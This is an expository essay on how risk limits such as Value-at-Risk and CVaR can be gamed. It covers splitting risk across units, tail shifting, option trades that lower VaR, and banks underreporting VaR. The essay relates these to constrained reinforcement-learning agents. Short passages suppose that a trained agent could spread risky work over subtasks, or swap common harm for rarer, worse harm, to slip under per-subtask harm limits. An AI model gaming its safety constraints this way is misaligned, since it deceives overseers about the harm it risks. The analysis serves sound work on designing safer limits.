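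Subadditivity concerns only the sum C + D. Critics object that combining risks can create new ones, as when one division's failure brings down another after a merger, but the merged firm's harm is then no longer C + D. The criticism is still a useful warning for people applying the axiom. Two robots that block each other's way may cause harm that neither would cause alone, and adding up separate measurements will leave that harm out. There may also be policy reasons to reject subadditivity. *Should the advanced measurement approach be replaced with the standardized measurement approach* (2016) suggests that a regulator might charge a large bank more than the total it would charge the bank's parts separately, to encourage very large institutions to split.

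In some models of operational and catastrophe losses, the tail is so heavy that the mean loss is infinite. *VaR at Its Extremes* (2025) points out that expected shortfall is then infinite for every exposure, while VaR can still rank them. Pooling such losses can increase risk, and *Universal Value-at-Risk superadditivity* (2026) studies portfolios whose VaR is at least the sum of their components' VaRs at every α. These problems matter less for agents whose harm score has a maximum, as in Tetteh and Fleming's locomotion tasks, because a bounded score has a finite mean.

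### One hundred bonds

VaR satisfies the first three axioms but not subadditivity, as a well-known example shows. Each of 100 independent bonds loses 100 with probability 1% and otherwise earns 2. An investor can buy one of each or 100 units of a single bond.

If N of the 100 bonds default, the diversified portfolio loses 100 on each of those and earns 2 on each of the others:

C = 100N − 2(100 − N) = 102N − 200

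The chance of more than two defaults is 7.9%, and the chance of more than three is 1.8%. At α = 5%, VaR is therefore the loss from three defaults, which is 106. The concentrated portfolio loses 10,000 if its bond defaults, but the probability of default is only 1%. Its VaR is therefore −200, the same as for a certain gain of 200.

| | One of each bond | 100 units of one bond |
|---|---|---|
| Expected profit | 98 | 98 |
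| VaR, α = 5% | 106 | −200 |
| CVaR, α = 5% | 152 | 1,840 |
| Chance of losing more than 1,000 | Less than one in a billion | 1% |

A single bond has a VaR of −2, so the VaRs of 100 different bonds add up to −200. A portfolio of all 100 has a VaR of 106, which breaks subadditivity. A single bond has a CVaR of 18.4, so the 100 CVaRs add up to 1,840, far above the portfolio's CVaR of 152.

A rule that VaR must not exceed zero would allow the concentrated portfolio and forbid the diversified one. Buying less of the diversified portfolio would not satisfy the rule, because by positive homogeneity its VaR is above zero at any size. The investor could divide the same money equally among five bonds and keep VaR at −200, since the chance of at least one default would be 4.9%. With six bonds, that chance would be 5.9% and VaR would rise to 1,500.

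Suppose a cautious investor would hold all 100 bonds without the rule, but responds to it by putting the money into five. CVaR then rises from 152 to 1,840. This is tail shifting, and the increase is much larger than the 7% in Basak and Shapiro's example.

The result depends on α. At α = 0.5%, a single bond has a VaR of 100, because its chance of default is now above α. The diversified portfolio has a VaR of 208, which is less than the separate VaRs' total of 10,000, so subadditivity holds. Hofert and McNeil (2015) showed in *Subadditivity of value-at-risk for bernoulli random variables* that VaR is subadditive for a portfolio of bonds when α is small enough, but that for any α some portfolios violate subadditivity. For instance, if the 100 bonds each had a 0.1% chance of default, VaR would again violate it at α = 0.5%.

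### Splitting a risk until it disappears

Actuarial Review's *Actuarial Expertise* defends VaR against this criticism. VaR is subadditive for a broad family of distributions that includes the normal. Subadditivity can fail when losses are very skewed, as with the bonds, when their tails are very heavy, or when they depend on each other in a special, highly asymmetric way. The article calls the last case a "circus trick" and recommends looking at VaR at several levels.

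That advice is reasonable for risks that nobody has arranged, but someone who wants to reduce measured risk can choose the arrangement. The most useful form of dependence is then an unusual one, in which only one unit can bear the loss. Suppose a firm has a 12% chance of losing 1,000 during the year. At α = 5%, its VaR is 1,000. The firm sets up three subsidiaries and agrees that the first will bear the loss if it occurs between January and April, the second between May and August, and the third after that. If each period has a 4% chance of the loss, each subsidiary has a VaR of zero, although the firm as a whole still has a 12% chance of losing 1,000.

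Wang describes the general method, which is to divide the possible outcomes into events that each have a probability below α and let each unit bear the loss in only one of them. With more than 1/α units, this works even for a loss that is certain to occur.

Payments between the units can push the total below zero. For example, a firm could have 21 units, each matched to one of 21 equally likely events (a probability of about 4.8% each). In its own event, a unit bears the firm's whole loss and pays an amount k to each of the 20 others. In any other event, it receives k. The payments cancel out across the firm, but every unit has a VaR of −k, and k can be arbitrarily large. Wang uses the term regulatory arbitrage for the amount by which splitting can reduce measured risk. He proved that this amount is infinite for VaR, whatever the original loss.

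European insurance rules use VaR with α = 0.5%, so hiding a loss with a probability of 2% would take only four companies. *Solvency II, or How to Sweep the Downside Risk Under the Carpet* (Weber, 2017) shows that a group with enough separately regulated companies can use transfer agreements to reduce its total capital requirement to the level that would apply if the best case were certain. Regulators could prevent this by assessing the whole group on one balance sheet, but Weber doubts they can easily do so for every relevant company, since some may be outside Europe.

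Weber's result also applies to measures that average part of the tail but leave out the most extreme outcomes. An evaluator who discards the worst 0.5% of episodes as outliers before averaging therefore allows the same kind of splitting.

Embrechts, Liu and Wang (2017), in *Quantile-based Risk Sharing*, worked out which split gives the lowest total. The first unit bears the loss in the worst α share of outcomes, the second bears it in the next-worst α share, and so on, with the last unit bearing whatever is left. The first unit takes all of the most severe losses, yet its VaR is zero. Wang and Wei (2020), in *Characterizing optimal allocations in quantile-based risk sharing*, contrast such mutually exclusive losses with classic risk sharing, in which the participants' losses rise and fall together.

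Independent firms could reach the same split without coordinating. Embrechts and colleagues model a market in which each firm minimizes its own VaR. If the total chance of a loss is no greater than the sum of the firms' tail allowances, this split is an equilibrium. The price of passing a loss to someone else is then zero, because no firm would pay to shed a loss that does not affect its VaR. They concede that assuming firms care only about regulatory capital is simplistic, but the same split can also be an equilibrium when firms minimize expected loss plus the cost of capital.

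The split is sensitive to errors, however. If a unit's chance of a loss is meant to be exactly α but is slightly higher, its VaR jumps from zero to a large number. Embrechts and colleagues prove that no optimal split is robust to small errors in the distribution of losses if any participant uses VaR, but that a robust optimal split exists if all participants use expected shortfall.

### What separate limits guarantee about the total

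The same work gives a bound for anyone who sets a separate limit for each of n desks, agents or subtasks. With the tail mass written as a subscript,

VaR_{nα}(C₁ + … + Cₙ) ≤ VaR_α(C₁) + … + VaR_α(Cₙ)

The total can exceed the sum of the individual VaRs only if at least one part exceeds its own VaR. Each part does so with probability at most α, so the chance that any of the n parts does is at most nα. For 20 agents with α = 5%, nα is 100%, so the bound places no limit on that chance.

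How often a task causes serious harm depends on whether its subtasks tend to cause harm in the same runs. Suppose a task has ten subtasks, each with a 4% chance of causing serious harm, which is within a 5% limit. If they always cause harm in the same runs, the whole task causes serious harm in 4% of runs. If they cause harm independently, the figure is 34%, and if no two ever cause harm in the same run, it is 40%.

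One remedy is to add up the harm from all agents and limit the total, like using a single balance sheet for a group of companies. Another is to divide the tail mass, so that each of 20 agents gets 0.25% and the bound holds for the total at 5%. Dividing the tail mass is stricter than necessary if the agents tend to fail together, and checking a limit of 0.25% takes many more test episodes than checking one of 5%. Neither remedy limits how severe the harm can be beyond the quantile.

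CVaR limits avoid the aggregation problem. Because CVaR is subadditive, the CVaR of the total loss is never more than the sum of the separate CVaRs at the same α, however the failures depend on each other. In the example with three subsidiaries, each has a CVaR of 800. The sum is 2,400, while the CVaR of the undivided loss is 1,000, so the firm would gain nothing from the split.

Splitting alone does not shift the tail, because total harm stays the same. The tail grows if someone uses the extra room under the limit to take more risk. Belhaj, Bourlès and Deroïan (2025), in *Risk-taking in financial networks*, model a related process among institutions that own shares in each other. Each institution keeps its probability of default below a fixed level, and a rare, large shock hits one of them at a time. Shares in the others help that institution survive, so it can invest more in risky assets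 without defaulting more often. Closer cross-ownership therefore raises expected shortfall, for every institution if the shock stays local and on average if it also weakens the others. The paper compares more and less connected networks under the same VaR rule, so it doesn't show how the institutions would behave without the rule.

An AI agent that can decide how to divide its work might have a similar opportunity. If training penalizes only subtasks with more than a 5% chance of harm, the agent could get more reward by spreading a risky job over several subtasks than by making it safer, and it could learn to do this without understanding the limit.

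### CVaR as a worst-case average

A second formula for CVaR, known as its dual form, explains both why splitting does not reduce it and how much weight it can give to rare events:

CVaR(C) = max over w of E[wC], subject to 0 ≤ w ≤ 1/α and E[w] = 1

Here w multiplies the probability of each outcome, so an outcome with w = 3 counts as if it were three times as likely. CVaR is the highest mean harm that such reweighting can produce if it multiplies no outcome's probability by more than 1/α. The mean is highest when the worst outcomes get the full weight of 1/α and all others get zero. Because the new probabilities must add up to 1, the outcomes with full weight make up exactly the worst α share, and CVaR is the average harm over that share.

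Subadditivity follows because the same w has to apply to both harms in C + D. When we measure C and D separately, each can have its own worst w, so the two maxima add up to at least the maximum for C + D. Artzner and colleagues showed that every coherent measure has the same structure, in that it is the worst mean over some set of probability distributions. The choice of set determines how cautious the measure is.

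For CVaR, the cap of 1/α determines the set. If the worst outcome has probability p, CVaR treats it as having probability p/α, or 1 if p is greater than α. At α = 5%, policy C's one-in-ten-thousand chance of a harm of 15,000 counts as 0.2%, which gives the CVaR of 30 in the earlier table. Policy B's 4% chance of a harm of 500 counts as 80%, which gives a CVaR of 400.

CVaR does grow with severity, but each unit of severe harm has at most 1/α times the weight that it has in the mean. If harm is never negative, then

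E[C] ≤ CVaR(C) ≤ E[C]/α

An expected-cost limit of 25 thus already guarantees that CVaR at α = 5% is at most 500.

Suppose a trader sells a contract that pays out 1 in an event with a probability of 0.01%. Under this cap, the possible payout adds at most 0.002 to CVaR at α = 5%. If buyers pay more than 0.002 for the contract, over 20 times the expected payout, selling it reduces the trader's measured risk. Armstrong and Brigo prove that, in a complete market, a trader can find a position that costs nothing, adds no measured risk and may make a profit if, and only if, some states have prices of at least 1/α times their probability. In the standard Black–Scholes model of stock prices, such states should exist at every α.

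*Mean-ρ portfolio selection and ρ-arbitrage for coherent risk measures* (2020) distinguishes ρ-arbitrage, in which market prices make a risk limit ineffective, from Wang's regulatory arbitrage, in which a firm weakens the limit by splitting a position. Coherence rules out gains from splitting but does not prevent ρ-arbitrage. The trader's risk measure also counts income against losses, whereas a constrained Markov decision process keeps reward and cost separate. A high reward therefore cannot reduce an agent's measured harm there, though it may still make the harm worthwhile to the agent.

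### Coherence without sensitivity to the tail

A coherent measure does not have to give the tail any extra weight. If α = 1, the cap on w is 1, every outcome keeps its original probability, and CVaR is the mean. The mean satisfies all four axioms, and no split can reduce it. But it gives policy B, with a harm of 500 in 4% of episodes, the same score as a policy that causes a harm of 20 every time. The largest possible harm is also a coherent measure, and it does not depend on how likely that harm is.

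A lack of coherence therefore cannot explain why expected-cost limits are weak in the tail. Daníelsson (2001), in *The Emperor has no Clothes*, lists regulatory VaR's failure to indicate potential losses and its lack of coherence as separate problems.

Conversely, some limits that respond strongly to severity are not coherent, such as a cap on the mean of squared harm, E[C²]. The mean is 90 for policy A, 10,000 for B and 22,500 for C, so a cap of 1,000 allows A and excludes the other two. No CVaR limit at α = 5% can allow A and exclude C, because they have the same CVaR. Doubling harm quadruples the squared measure, which violates positive homogeneity but also lets the measure separate A from C.

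Armstrong and Brigo argue for limits of this general kind, in which the penalty grows faster than the loss. They consider a trader who benefits from gains and does not care about losses. They prove that in a market with finitely many assets and linear prices, such a limit restrains even this trader unless the market offers a profit with no possibility of loss.

However, splitting harm among several agents can lower the total score these measures give it. The entropic risk measure, (1/γ) ln E[exp(γC)], gives severe harm exponentially more weight. With γ = 0.01, a 1% chance of a harm of 1,000 scores 540. If ten agents each cause a tenth of that harm in the same event, each scores 1.7, for a total of 17. With more and smaller shares, the total approaches the mean of 10. *Inf-convolution and optimal risk sharing with countable sets of risk measures* (2020) notes that under Wang's definition the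 entropic measure has limited regulatory arbitrage, meaning that splitting reduces it by a finite amount. A designer who wants to keep the penalty on severe harm would have to apply the measure to the agents' combined harm.

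## Whether limiting the average of the tail removes the problem

A CVaR limit would have served the delivery robot's operator better than the cap on probability did. Limiting the average harm in the worst 4% of episodes to 100 would have forced the operator to prevent the battery fire, because spending the budget on the other two hazards leaves that average at 250.

Something similar happens to Basak and Shapiro's investor when the limit depends on the size of losses. But that investor already dislikes losses, and the results are much less favourable for traders who hardly care how large an extreme loss is.

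### A limit on expected losses

As an alternative to the VaR limit, Basak and Shapiro propose a cap on the average shortfall below the floor F:

E[ξ (F − W(T))⁺] ≤ ε

Here (F − W(T))⁺ is the amount by which final wealth falls below the floor, or zero if it does not. Because each shortfall is multiplied by its state price ξ, the left side is today's cost of fully insuring against the shortfall. When ε is 0, the investor is a portfolio insurer, and when ε is large enough, the investor behaves as if there were no limit.

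Proposition 4 gives the solution when the limit binds:

W(T) = I(z₁ξ) in good states

W(T) = F in intermediate states

W(T) = I((z₁ − z₂)ξ) in bad states

The multiplier z₁ is the value of an extra unit of initial wealth, and z₂ is the penalty per unit of violation. Under the VaR limit, the investor earned a flat bonus for reaching the floor and nothing for getting closer to it. Under the new limit, each unit of shortfall removed earns z₂ξ, so a unit of wealth below the floor costs the investor (z₁ − z₂)ξ instead of z₁ξ. Basak and Shapiro prove that z₁ − z₂ is no larger than the multiplier of an investor without a limit, so the constrained investor ends every bad state with at least as much wealth as the unconstrained one.

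The next table uses the earlier numerical example (logarithmic utility, a floor of 0.9 and a one-year horizon), with ε equal to 1% of initial wealth. The figures follow from Propositions 1 and 4.

| | No limit | VaR limit, α = 1% | Expected-loss limit, ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth in good states, relative to no limit | 100% | 89% | 89% |
| Wealth in the worst states, relative to no limit | 100% | 89% | 165% |
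| Chance of a loss above 10% | 28% | 1% | 3.3% |
| Chance of a loss above 60% | 0.4% | 1% | 0.006% |
| Average loss in the worst 1% (CVaR) | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.35 |

Both limits cost the investor about a ninth of good-state wealth. At that cost, the VaR limit makes losses above 10% as rare as possible. The expected-loss limit allows three times as many of these losses but nearly eliminates the severe ones.

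The expected-loss limit also removes the incentive for large late bets. Final wealth now changes smoothly from one state to the next, so the investor never holds a larger share of wealth in stocks than an investor without a limit would.

### What the loss ratios measure

Basak and Shapiro also compare the two limits across 81 combinations of risk aversion, α, ε and horizon. For each, they divide the present value of losses in the worst α share of states under the VaR limit by the same quantity under the expected-loss limit. With logarithmic utility, a three-month horizon, an α of 5% and an ε of 1%, the ratio is 192%. These losses are worth 1.7% of initial wealth under the VaR limit, so they must be worth about 0.9% under the expected-loss limit.

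The ratios run from 101% to 1,605%. Of the 81, 38 lie between two and ten times, 41 are lower and two are higher.

The large ratios come partly from the choice of ε. Losses under the expected-loss limit are worth at most ε, while losses under the VaR limit grow with α, the horizon and the investor's appetite for risk. For the logarithmic investor with a one-year horizon and an α of 5%, losses under the VaR limit are worth about 5% of initial wealth, so the ratio is 496% when ε is 1% and 993% when ε is 0.5%. More cautious investors with a three-month horizon have ratios of 101% to 108%, because they would hardly exceed the cap anyway.

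A ratio like 496% therefore almost entirely reflects how much a strict cap on expected losses reduces them, since the VaR limit adds at most 10%.

### From expected losses to CVaR

Basak and Shapiro's limit uses a fixed floor and weights losses by state prices, so it is not quite a CVaR limit. They considered a measure much like CVaR but chose this simpler one because CVaR mixes a quantile with an average.

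The fixed floor makes little difference. By Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, a policy has a CVaR of at most c exactly when there is some line z for which

E[(C − z)⁺] ≤ α(c − z)

A CVaR limit is therefore an expected-loss limit in which the optimizer may choose the line.

The weights matter more. In a footnote, Basak and Shapiro solve the problem with ordinary probabilities and find that wealth in the bad states becomes I(z₁ξ − z₂). They say the implications are robust to this change, and for practical purposes they are, but in the most expensive states the investor now ends up with less wealth than an investor without a limit. Removing a unit of shortfall is worth a fixed z₂ however expensive the state is, and z₁ is higher than it would be without the limit, so z₁ξ − z₂ is higher too once ξ is large enough.

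So a CVaR limit can also worsen the very worst outcomes of an investor who dislikes losses. The effect is negligible in the numerical example. With a cap that allows the same average shortfall as in the table, the affected states have a total probability of a few in a billion, and wealth there is at most 11% lower. The effect arises because CVaR gives a unit of severe harm a bounded weight, while the market price of a unit of wealth in a terrible state has no upper bound.

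### Traders who barely feel large losses

Basak and Shapiro's investor would pay a great deal to avoid ruin, but people who take risks with other people's money often would not. A trader who loses a billion dollars may lose a job and a reputation, but would lose nothing more by losing ten billion. A bank's shareholders can lose only what they paid for their shares. Economists call this limited liability, and Armstrong and Brigo model its extreme form with the utility function x⁺, which counts gains in full and ignores losses.

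A milder version is the tendency to take risks once behind. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described it with an S-shaped utility function, concave for gains and convex for losses. In *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management*, Armstrong and Brigo (2017) examined how a VaR or CVaR limit affects a trader with such preferences.

The result depends on the far left of the curve, where displeasure grows more slowly than the loss. If displeasure is the square root of the loss, a loss 100 times as large is ten times as unpleasant. Making a loss 100 times as large and 100 times rarer then reduces its expected unpleasantness to a tenth. The mean loss stays the same, and so does the loss's contribution to CVaR if the loss was already rarer than α.

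### A larger and rarer loss with the same CVaR

The proof uses a payoff with only two values. The trader loses H if the market ends in its worst share p of outcomes, with p smaller than α, and gains G otherwise. The worst α share of outcomes then contains the loss and some of the gains, so

CVaR = [pH − (α − p)G] / α

With a CVaR limit of 1, the largest loss that the trader may accept is

H = α(1 + G)/p − G

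which grows without bound as p shrinks. The next step is to check what the position costs. Let m be the market price of one unit of wealth in the worst outcomes, divided by their probability p. With an interest rate of zero, the whole position costs G − αm(1 + G). It is free when

G = αm / (1 − αm)

The gain thus depends on the loss only through m. Rarer and worse market outcomes have a higher m because buyers pay more per unit of probability to insure against them. The trader sells that insurance and finances the gain with the proceeds.

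The table below applies these formulas to the market in Basak and Shapiro's example, with α = 5%. Every position in the table costs nothing and has a CVaR of exactly 1.

| Chance of the loss | Price relative to probability, m | Gain | Loss | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.7 | 0.16 | 5.6 | 0.10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.5 | 0.29 | 650 | 0.23 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 6.7 | 0.50 | 75,000 | 0.43 |

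From the top row of the table to the bottom, the gain triples and the loss becomes more than 13,000 times larger. The larger loss hardly matters to a trader with square-root displeasure, because the expected displeasure falls from 0.024 to 0.0003. A trader who maximizes expected profit and has no limited liability would also prefer the bottom row.

If m has no upper bound, αm eventually reaches 1 and the gain becomes as large as the trader likes. Armstrong and Brigo conclude that this trader can get as close to the maximum of the utility function with the CVaR limit as without it. The same is true of a VaR limit, which is weaker.

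This result shows that the limit fails to restrain the trader, which is different from shifting risk into the tail. A trader who doesn't mind extreme losses and can trade freely would take unlimited risks even without the limit, so the limit can't make the risk much worse. It can still change the form of the risk, because selling insurance against very rare events brings in more money for the same CVaR allowance than selling it against fairly common ones.

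### Why scaling defeats a coherent limit

Armstrong and Brigo extend the argument to every coherent risk measure ρ. A ρ-arbitrage is a position that costs zero or less, has a measured risk of zero or less, and has some chance of a gain. Unlike an ordinary arbitrage, it can lose money.

Suppose that a trader already holds a portfolio Y that meets the limit, and adds k units of X. By subadditivity and then positive homogeneity,

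ρ(Y + kX) ≤ ρ(Y) + kρ(X) ≤ ρ(Y)

The new portfolio meets the limit for every k. If the trader can buy any quantity at the quoted price, the portfolio costs no more than Y did. But its average gain, ignoring losses, grows without bound as k increases, so a trader who counts only gains can reach any target. This is the basis of Armstrong and Brigo's objection to positive homogeneity.

They also prove the converse, that if a limit fails to restrain a trader who counts only gains, the market must contain a ρ-arbitrage. Whether a CVaR limit restrains such traders therefore depends on what the market offers, although firms and regulators usually set limits without looking at market conditions.

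### What real markets offer

For the two-value payoff, the complete-market condition given earlier requires αm to reach 1, so for α = 5% the price must be 20 times the probability. The Black–Scholes model contains such states, but they can be extremely unlikely. In the market used for the table, m reaches 20 only for an event with a probability of about one in 50 trillion. The matching loss is more than two trillion times the gain, so the seller could never cover it and no buyer would pay for the insurance.

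This makes the theorem a weaker description of that market, but the pattern in the table still holds. The limit allows a loss of 75,000 with a CVaR of 1 long before it becomes useless.

Without options, the trade is much harder to find. If all assets have normally distributed returns, a portfolio's CVaR at α = 1% is 2.665 times its standard deviation minus its mean. A portfolio that costs nothing then has a CVaR of zero or less only if its expected profit is at least 2.665 standard deviations. Armstrong and Brigo consider such a ratio unrealistic over a year or less. For VaR the multiple is 2.326, so with normal returns the two limits differ only in how strict they are.

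The threshold also falls as α rises. Herdegen and Khan (2021), in *Mean-ρ portfolio selection and ρ-arbitrage for coherent risk measures*, give the example of a market in which the best available ratio is 2.5 and a CVaR limit works only for α below about 1.6%.

Armstrong and Brigo ran a test using real bid and ask prices from five days in February 2014 for S&P 500 stock index options that expired on 22 March. They searched for the smallest α at which some portfolio, bought and held until expiry, was a ρ-arbitrage for CVaR.

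The answer depends on how likely the index is to reach each level, so they tried two probability models. The first was a GARCH model, in which volatile days tend to follow volatile days, fitted to past returns. They ran it twice for each day, with a million simulated returns per run, and the smallest α ranged from less than 0.01% to 0.39%. The second was a mixture of two normal distributions fitted to the option prices, and it gave a smallest α below 0.01% on all five days. CVaR at a larger α is never higher, so a limit at 1% or 5% would have been ineffective in all of these tests.

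These results are suggestive but fragile. Two runs of the same GARCH model for 10 February gave less than 0.01% and 0.19%, so the simulation error is large compared with the quantity being estimated. The mixture model was only meant to stay close to market prices, and its ρ-arbitrages presumably come from far-off index levels where the fitted curve and the quoted prices disagree. A trader who acted on them would be betting on the probability model where there is hardly any data, but a bank that calculates CVaR with the same model would approve the bet.

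### Why no CVaR-like limit is safe in every market

A stricter coherent measure would not solve the problem in general. Herdegen and Khan prove that, for any positively homogeneous measure less conservative than the worst-case measure (the largest possible loss), there is an arbitrage-free market where a trader can raise expected profit and lower measured risk at the same time, without limit.

A single asset is enough. Suppose that one unit costs nothing, loses 1 with probability 0.1%, and gains 0.1 otherwise. It isn't an ordinary arbitrage, because it can lose. At α = 5%, its CVaR is

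(0.001 × 1 − 0.049 × 0.1) / 0.05 = −0.078

A thousand units have a CVaR of −78 and could still lose 1,000. Lowering α to 1% raises the CVaR to 0.01 per unit, or 100 for ten thousand units, so a limit at that level does restrain the trader. But if the loss is ten times rarer, the CVaR falls below zero again.

The theorem applies only to positively homogeneous measures, and it establishes only that each has at least one bad market. A cap on the worst possible loss would avoid this result, but it would rule out nearly every risky position, and nobody could comply with it for harms with no natural maximum.

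### Firms that have nothing left to lose

Armstrong and Brigo's trader can owe unlimited amounts. *On the equivalence between Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall in non-concave optimization* (Chen, Stadje and Zhang, 2020) instead studies a company whose wealth cannot fall below zero. As with the life insurer described earlier, the company's managers act for its shareholders.

As in that example, a VaR limit makes default rarer but still leaves creditors with nothing when it happens. Chen and colleagues prove that an expected-loss limit like Basak and Shapiro's can lead to the same portfolio as the VaR limit.

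The reason is that all defaults have the same size. If the regulator's threshold is L and the company ends every default with nothing, each shortfall is L, so the expected-loss limit becomes

L · E[ξ · 1{default}] ≤ ε

The company defaults in the most expensive states. Because the severity of default cannot vary, limiting the average of the tail only fixes the number of states in which the company defaults, just as a VaR limit does.

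Similarly, if a robot can only break completely or not at all, a CVaR limit would control how often it breaks.

### Penalties that grow faster than the loss

Armstrong and Brigo's remedy is a penalty that grows faster than the loss. In their 2017 paper, the risk manager limits the average of (loss)^γ, with γ greater than 1.

The two-value payoff shows why this works. If the mean of the squared loss may not exceed B, then pH² ≤ B, so the largest allowed loss is √(B/p). This still grows as p shrinks, but more slowly than under CVaR. Selling insurance for that loss brings in

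m · p · H = m√(Bp)

For the three rows of the earlier table, the proceeds are 0.27, 0.045 and 0.007 times √B. Because m rises too slowly to make up for the smaller p, rarer catastrophes now bring in less money instead of more, and the trader has no reason to look for them.

For a trader whose utility from gains has no maximum, the limit binds in a complete market exactly when the average of (ξ/E[ξ])^(γ/(γ − 1)) is finite. This average is always finite in the Black–Scholes market, so even γ = 1.01 restrains the trader, though with γ close to 1 the limit may take effect only at enormous losses. By contrast, if a trader with only a CVaR limit pursues ever higher utility, the risk manager's average loss penalty grows without bound. Armstrong and Brigo concede that this "infinitely bad" outcome requires a complete market and that the outcome in a real market would be only very bad.

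In *Sensitivity to large losses and ρ-arbitrage for convex risk measures*, Herdegen and Khan (2022) identify the property such measures share as strong sensitivity to large losses, meaning that every position that can lose money has a positive measured risk once it is large enough. CVaR lacks this property, because the measured risk of the single asset above only becomes more negative as the trader buys more.

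The entropic measure from the previous section passes. With γ = 1, its value for k units of the asset is

ln(0.999 e^(−0.1k) + 0.001 e^k)

which is negative for six units and positive for seven. A limit of zero would therefore stop the trader at six units. In general, Herdegen and Khan look at measured risk per unit as a position grows without bound. For a broad class of convex measures, the limit prevents ρ-arbitrage in every arbitrage-free market exactly when this ratio approaches the worst possible loss per unit. They also propose a Loss Sensitive Expected Shortfall that has this property and is no harder to compute than ordinary expected shortfall.

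These measures are hard to estimate. The squared loss in the bottom row of the table averages about 5,600, all of it from an event with a one-in-a-million chance. An estimate from fewer than a million observations will probably be near zero. A faster-growing penalty therefore restrains an optimizer only if whoever sets the limit knows enough about the far tail to apply it.

### Limits that apply throughout trading

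Another reply is to keep the CVaR limit but recalculate CVaR throughout trading, as in Cuoco's model. A trader with only stocks and bonds then cannot build the two-value payoff, because doing so could require a stock position far larger than the limit allows.

For a single stock and α = 1%, the re-evaluated CVaR limit from that earlier discussion is

Π (2.665 σ√Δ − μΔ) ≤ R

This caps the stock position Π only if the expression in brackets is positive. That requires the ratio of expected return to volatility, μ/σ, to be below 2.665/√Δ, where Δ is the length of the window in years. For a one-year window, the threshold is 2.665, the same as in the normal market. For 30 trading days it is about 7.7, and for one day about 42. A limit over a short window therefore restrains even a trader who is indifferent to extreme losses.

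The effect on the tail is large. In the earlier example with a 30-day window, a CVaR limit of 0.116 allowed at most about 0.55 in the stock. A trader who held that amount all year would have a one-in-a-million chance of losing more than 0.57, about five times the limit. With the two-value payoff, the loss at the same probability was 75,000 times the limit.

As before, options undo this, because the trader can buy the two-value payoff directly. Armstrong and Brigo note that a window shorter than the trader's horizon doesn't stop the trader either, because the trader can choose options that mature when the window ends and keep the proceeds in bonds.

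### Which assumptions could hold for a trained agent

The argument against CVaR requires a decision-maker that is indifferent to large losses, can choose a payoff for every state, and can operate at unlimited scale. A trained agent can easily be indifferent to large losses, because its reward may leave harm entirely to the separate cost signal. An agent whose reward stops when it crashes is less indifferent, but it loses the same reward from a crash that ends the episode however much damage the crash does to others.

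A robot's speed and weight limit how much harm it can do. A software agent that can send one message can often send a million, so rate limits and spending caps matter more for software agents.

The scaling proof also requires a position that can do harm but has a measured risk of zero or less. Such a position can exist in finance because gains offset losses, but not in constrained reinforcement learning when harm has its own cost signal that is never negative. Any policy that can do harm then has a positive CVaR, and doing k times as much harm multiplies that CVaR by k, so it exceeds the limit once k is large enough. This protection disappears if a designer lets benefits cancel harms within the cost signal, for example by limiting the CVaR of net damage.

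Tail shifting can still occur under a CVaR limit, even outside financial markets, because an agent can exchange common harm for rare harm. Suppose an agent can choose between two policies. The first earns a reward of 10 and causes a harm of 30 in 6% of episodes. The second earns 9 and causes a harm of 12,500 in one in 10,000 episodes. Without a limit, the agent picks the first. At α = 5%, the first policy has a CVaR of 30 and the second has a CVaR of 25, so a CVaR limit of 25 makes the agent switch. Mean harm falls from 1.8 to 1.25, but the worst outcome becomes more than 400 times as bad.

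How often this would happen depends on whether policies that risk rarer disasters earn more. In the market, rarer disasters reliably paid better for the same CVaR, because buyers of insurance bid up the price of covering them. No such mechanism sets the rewards of a robot or a coding agent. Skipping a safety check may save the same amount of time whether the accident it prevents is common or rare, and then the agent has no reason to prefer risking the rarer one. But an agent that trades in financial markets could face the same prices as Armstrong and Brigo's trader, and if its designers limit the CVaR of its net losses, all three assumptions could come close to holding.

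## What banks did under Value-at-Risk

Banks have traded under VaR rules since the late 1990s, so their record is a long test of how people behave when a quantile measures their risk. The rules come from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, an international body of central banks and regulators whose standards national authorities turn into law. Under its 1996 rules, a bank may estimate the VaR of its trading positions with its own model, using a tail mass of 1%. It must hold capital of at least three times its ten-day VaR. A higher VaR therefore requires more capital, but the rules don't cap VaR, though banks set VaR limits for their own trading desks.

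Critics have made three easily confused claims about this system. The first is that banks understated their VaR, and the second is that they held risks of large losses that even a correct VaR would not show. The third, the only one that describes tail shifting, is that VaR rules led banks to hold more of those risks than they otherwise would have.

These claims need different evidence. If a bank understates VaR, its losses exceed the reported figure too often. If its risks lie beyond the quantile, losses exceed VaR about as often as they should but are very large when they do. To tell whether the VaR rule shifted risk into the tail, a researcher has to know how much tail risk the bank would have held without it.

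### An option trade that lowers VaR

Banks had the means to hide tail risk. Daníelsson, building on work by Ahn and co-authors, describes how a bank can lower its VaR with two kinds of option.

Suppose that a bank loses 10 on 2% of days and 20 on another 0.5%, and never loses more than 5 on the rest. Its VaR at α = 1% is 10, and it would like to report 5. It buys an option that pays back any loss above 5. To raise the money, it sells options that require it to pay out the amount by which the original loss exceeds 10. (Daníelsson calls the option sold a call, but only a put, which pays out when values fall, has the effect he describes.)

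If every option is priced at its average payout, the protection costs 0.175 and each option sold brings in 0.05, so the bank sells 3.5 options to pay for the protection.

| | Before the trade | After the trade |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on 2% of days | 10 | 5 |
| Loss on 0.5% of days | 20 | 40 |
| VaR, α = 1% | 10 | 5 |
| CVaR, α = 1% | 15 | 22.5 |

The trade halves VaR and doubles the worst loss. Daníelsson says it also lowers expected profit. At the prices assumed here, expected profit falls only by the fees the bank pays to option dealers.

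Daníelsson notes that a bank is allowed to do this. A regulator counting the days on which losses exceed VaR would also find nothing wrong, because there are fewer than a 1% VaR allows. But the example shows only that the trade is possible, and a bank has easier ways to lower its VaR.

### Why a bank might report too little

Regulators check a bank's model by counting exceptions, which are days when the bank loses more than its reported VaR. A correct 1% VaR produces two or three exceptions a year. A bank with up to four in a year faces no penalty. With five or more, its capital multiplier rises in steps from three, reaching four at ten exceptions, and the supervisor may also demand a new model.

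The higher multiplier does little more than offset the capital a bank saves by underreporting its VaR. If losses are normally distributed, a bank that reports three-quarters of its true VaR will have about ten exceptions a year. Its multiplier then rises from three to four, so it must hold three times its true VaR in capital, the same as an honest bank. A bank that reports half its true VaR needs only two-thirds of an honest bank's capital even at the highest multiplier, so any further deterrent has to come from the supervisor.

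The penalty also comes late, so a bank that is short of capital can hold less of it now and hope to be in better shape when the multiplier goes up.

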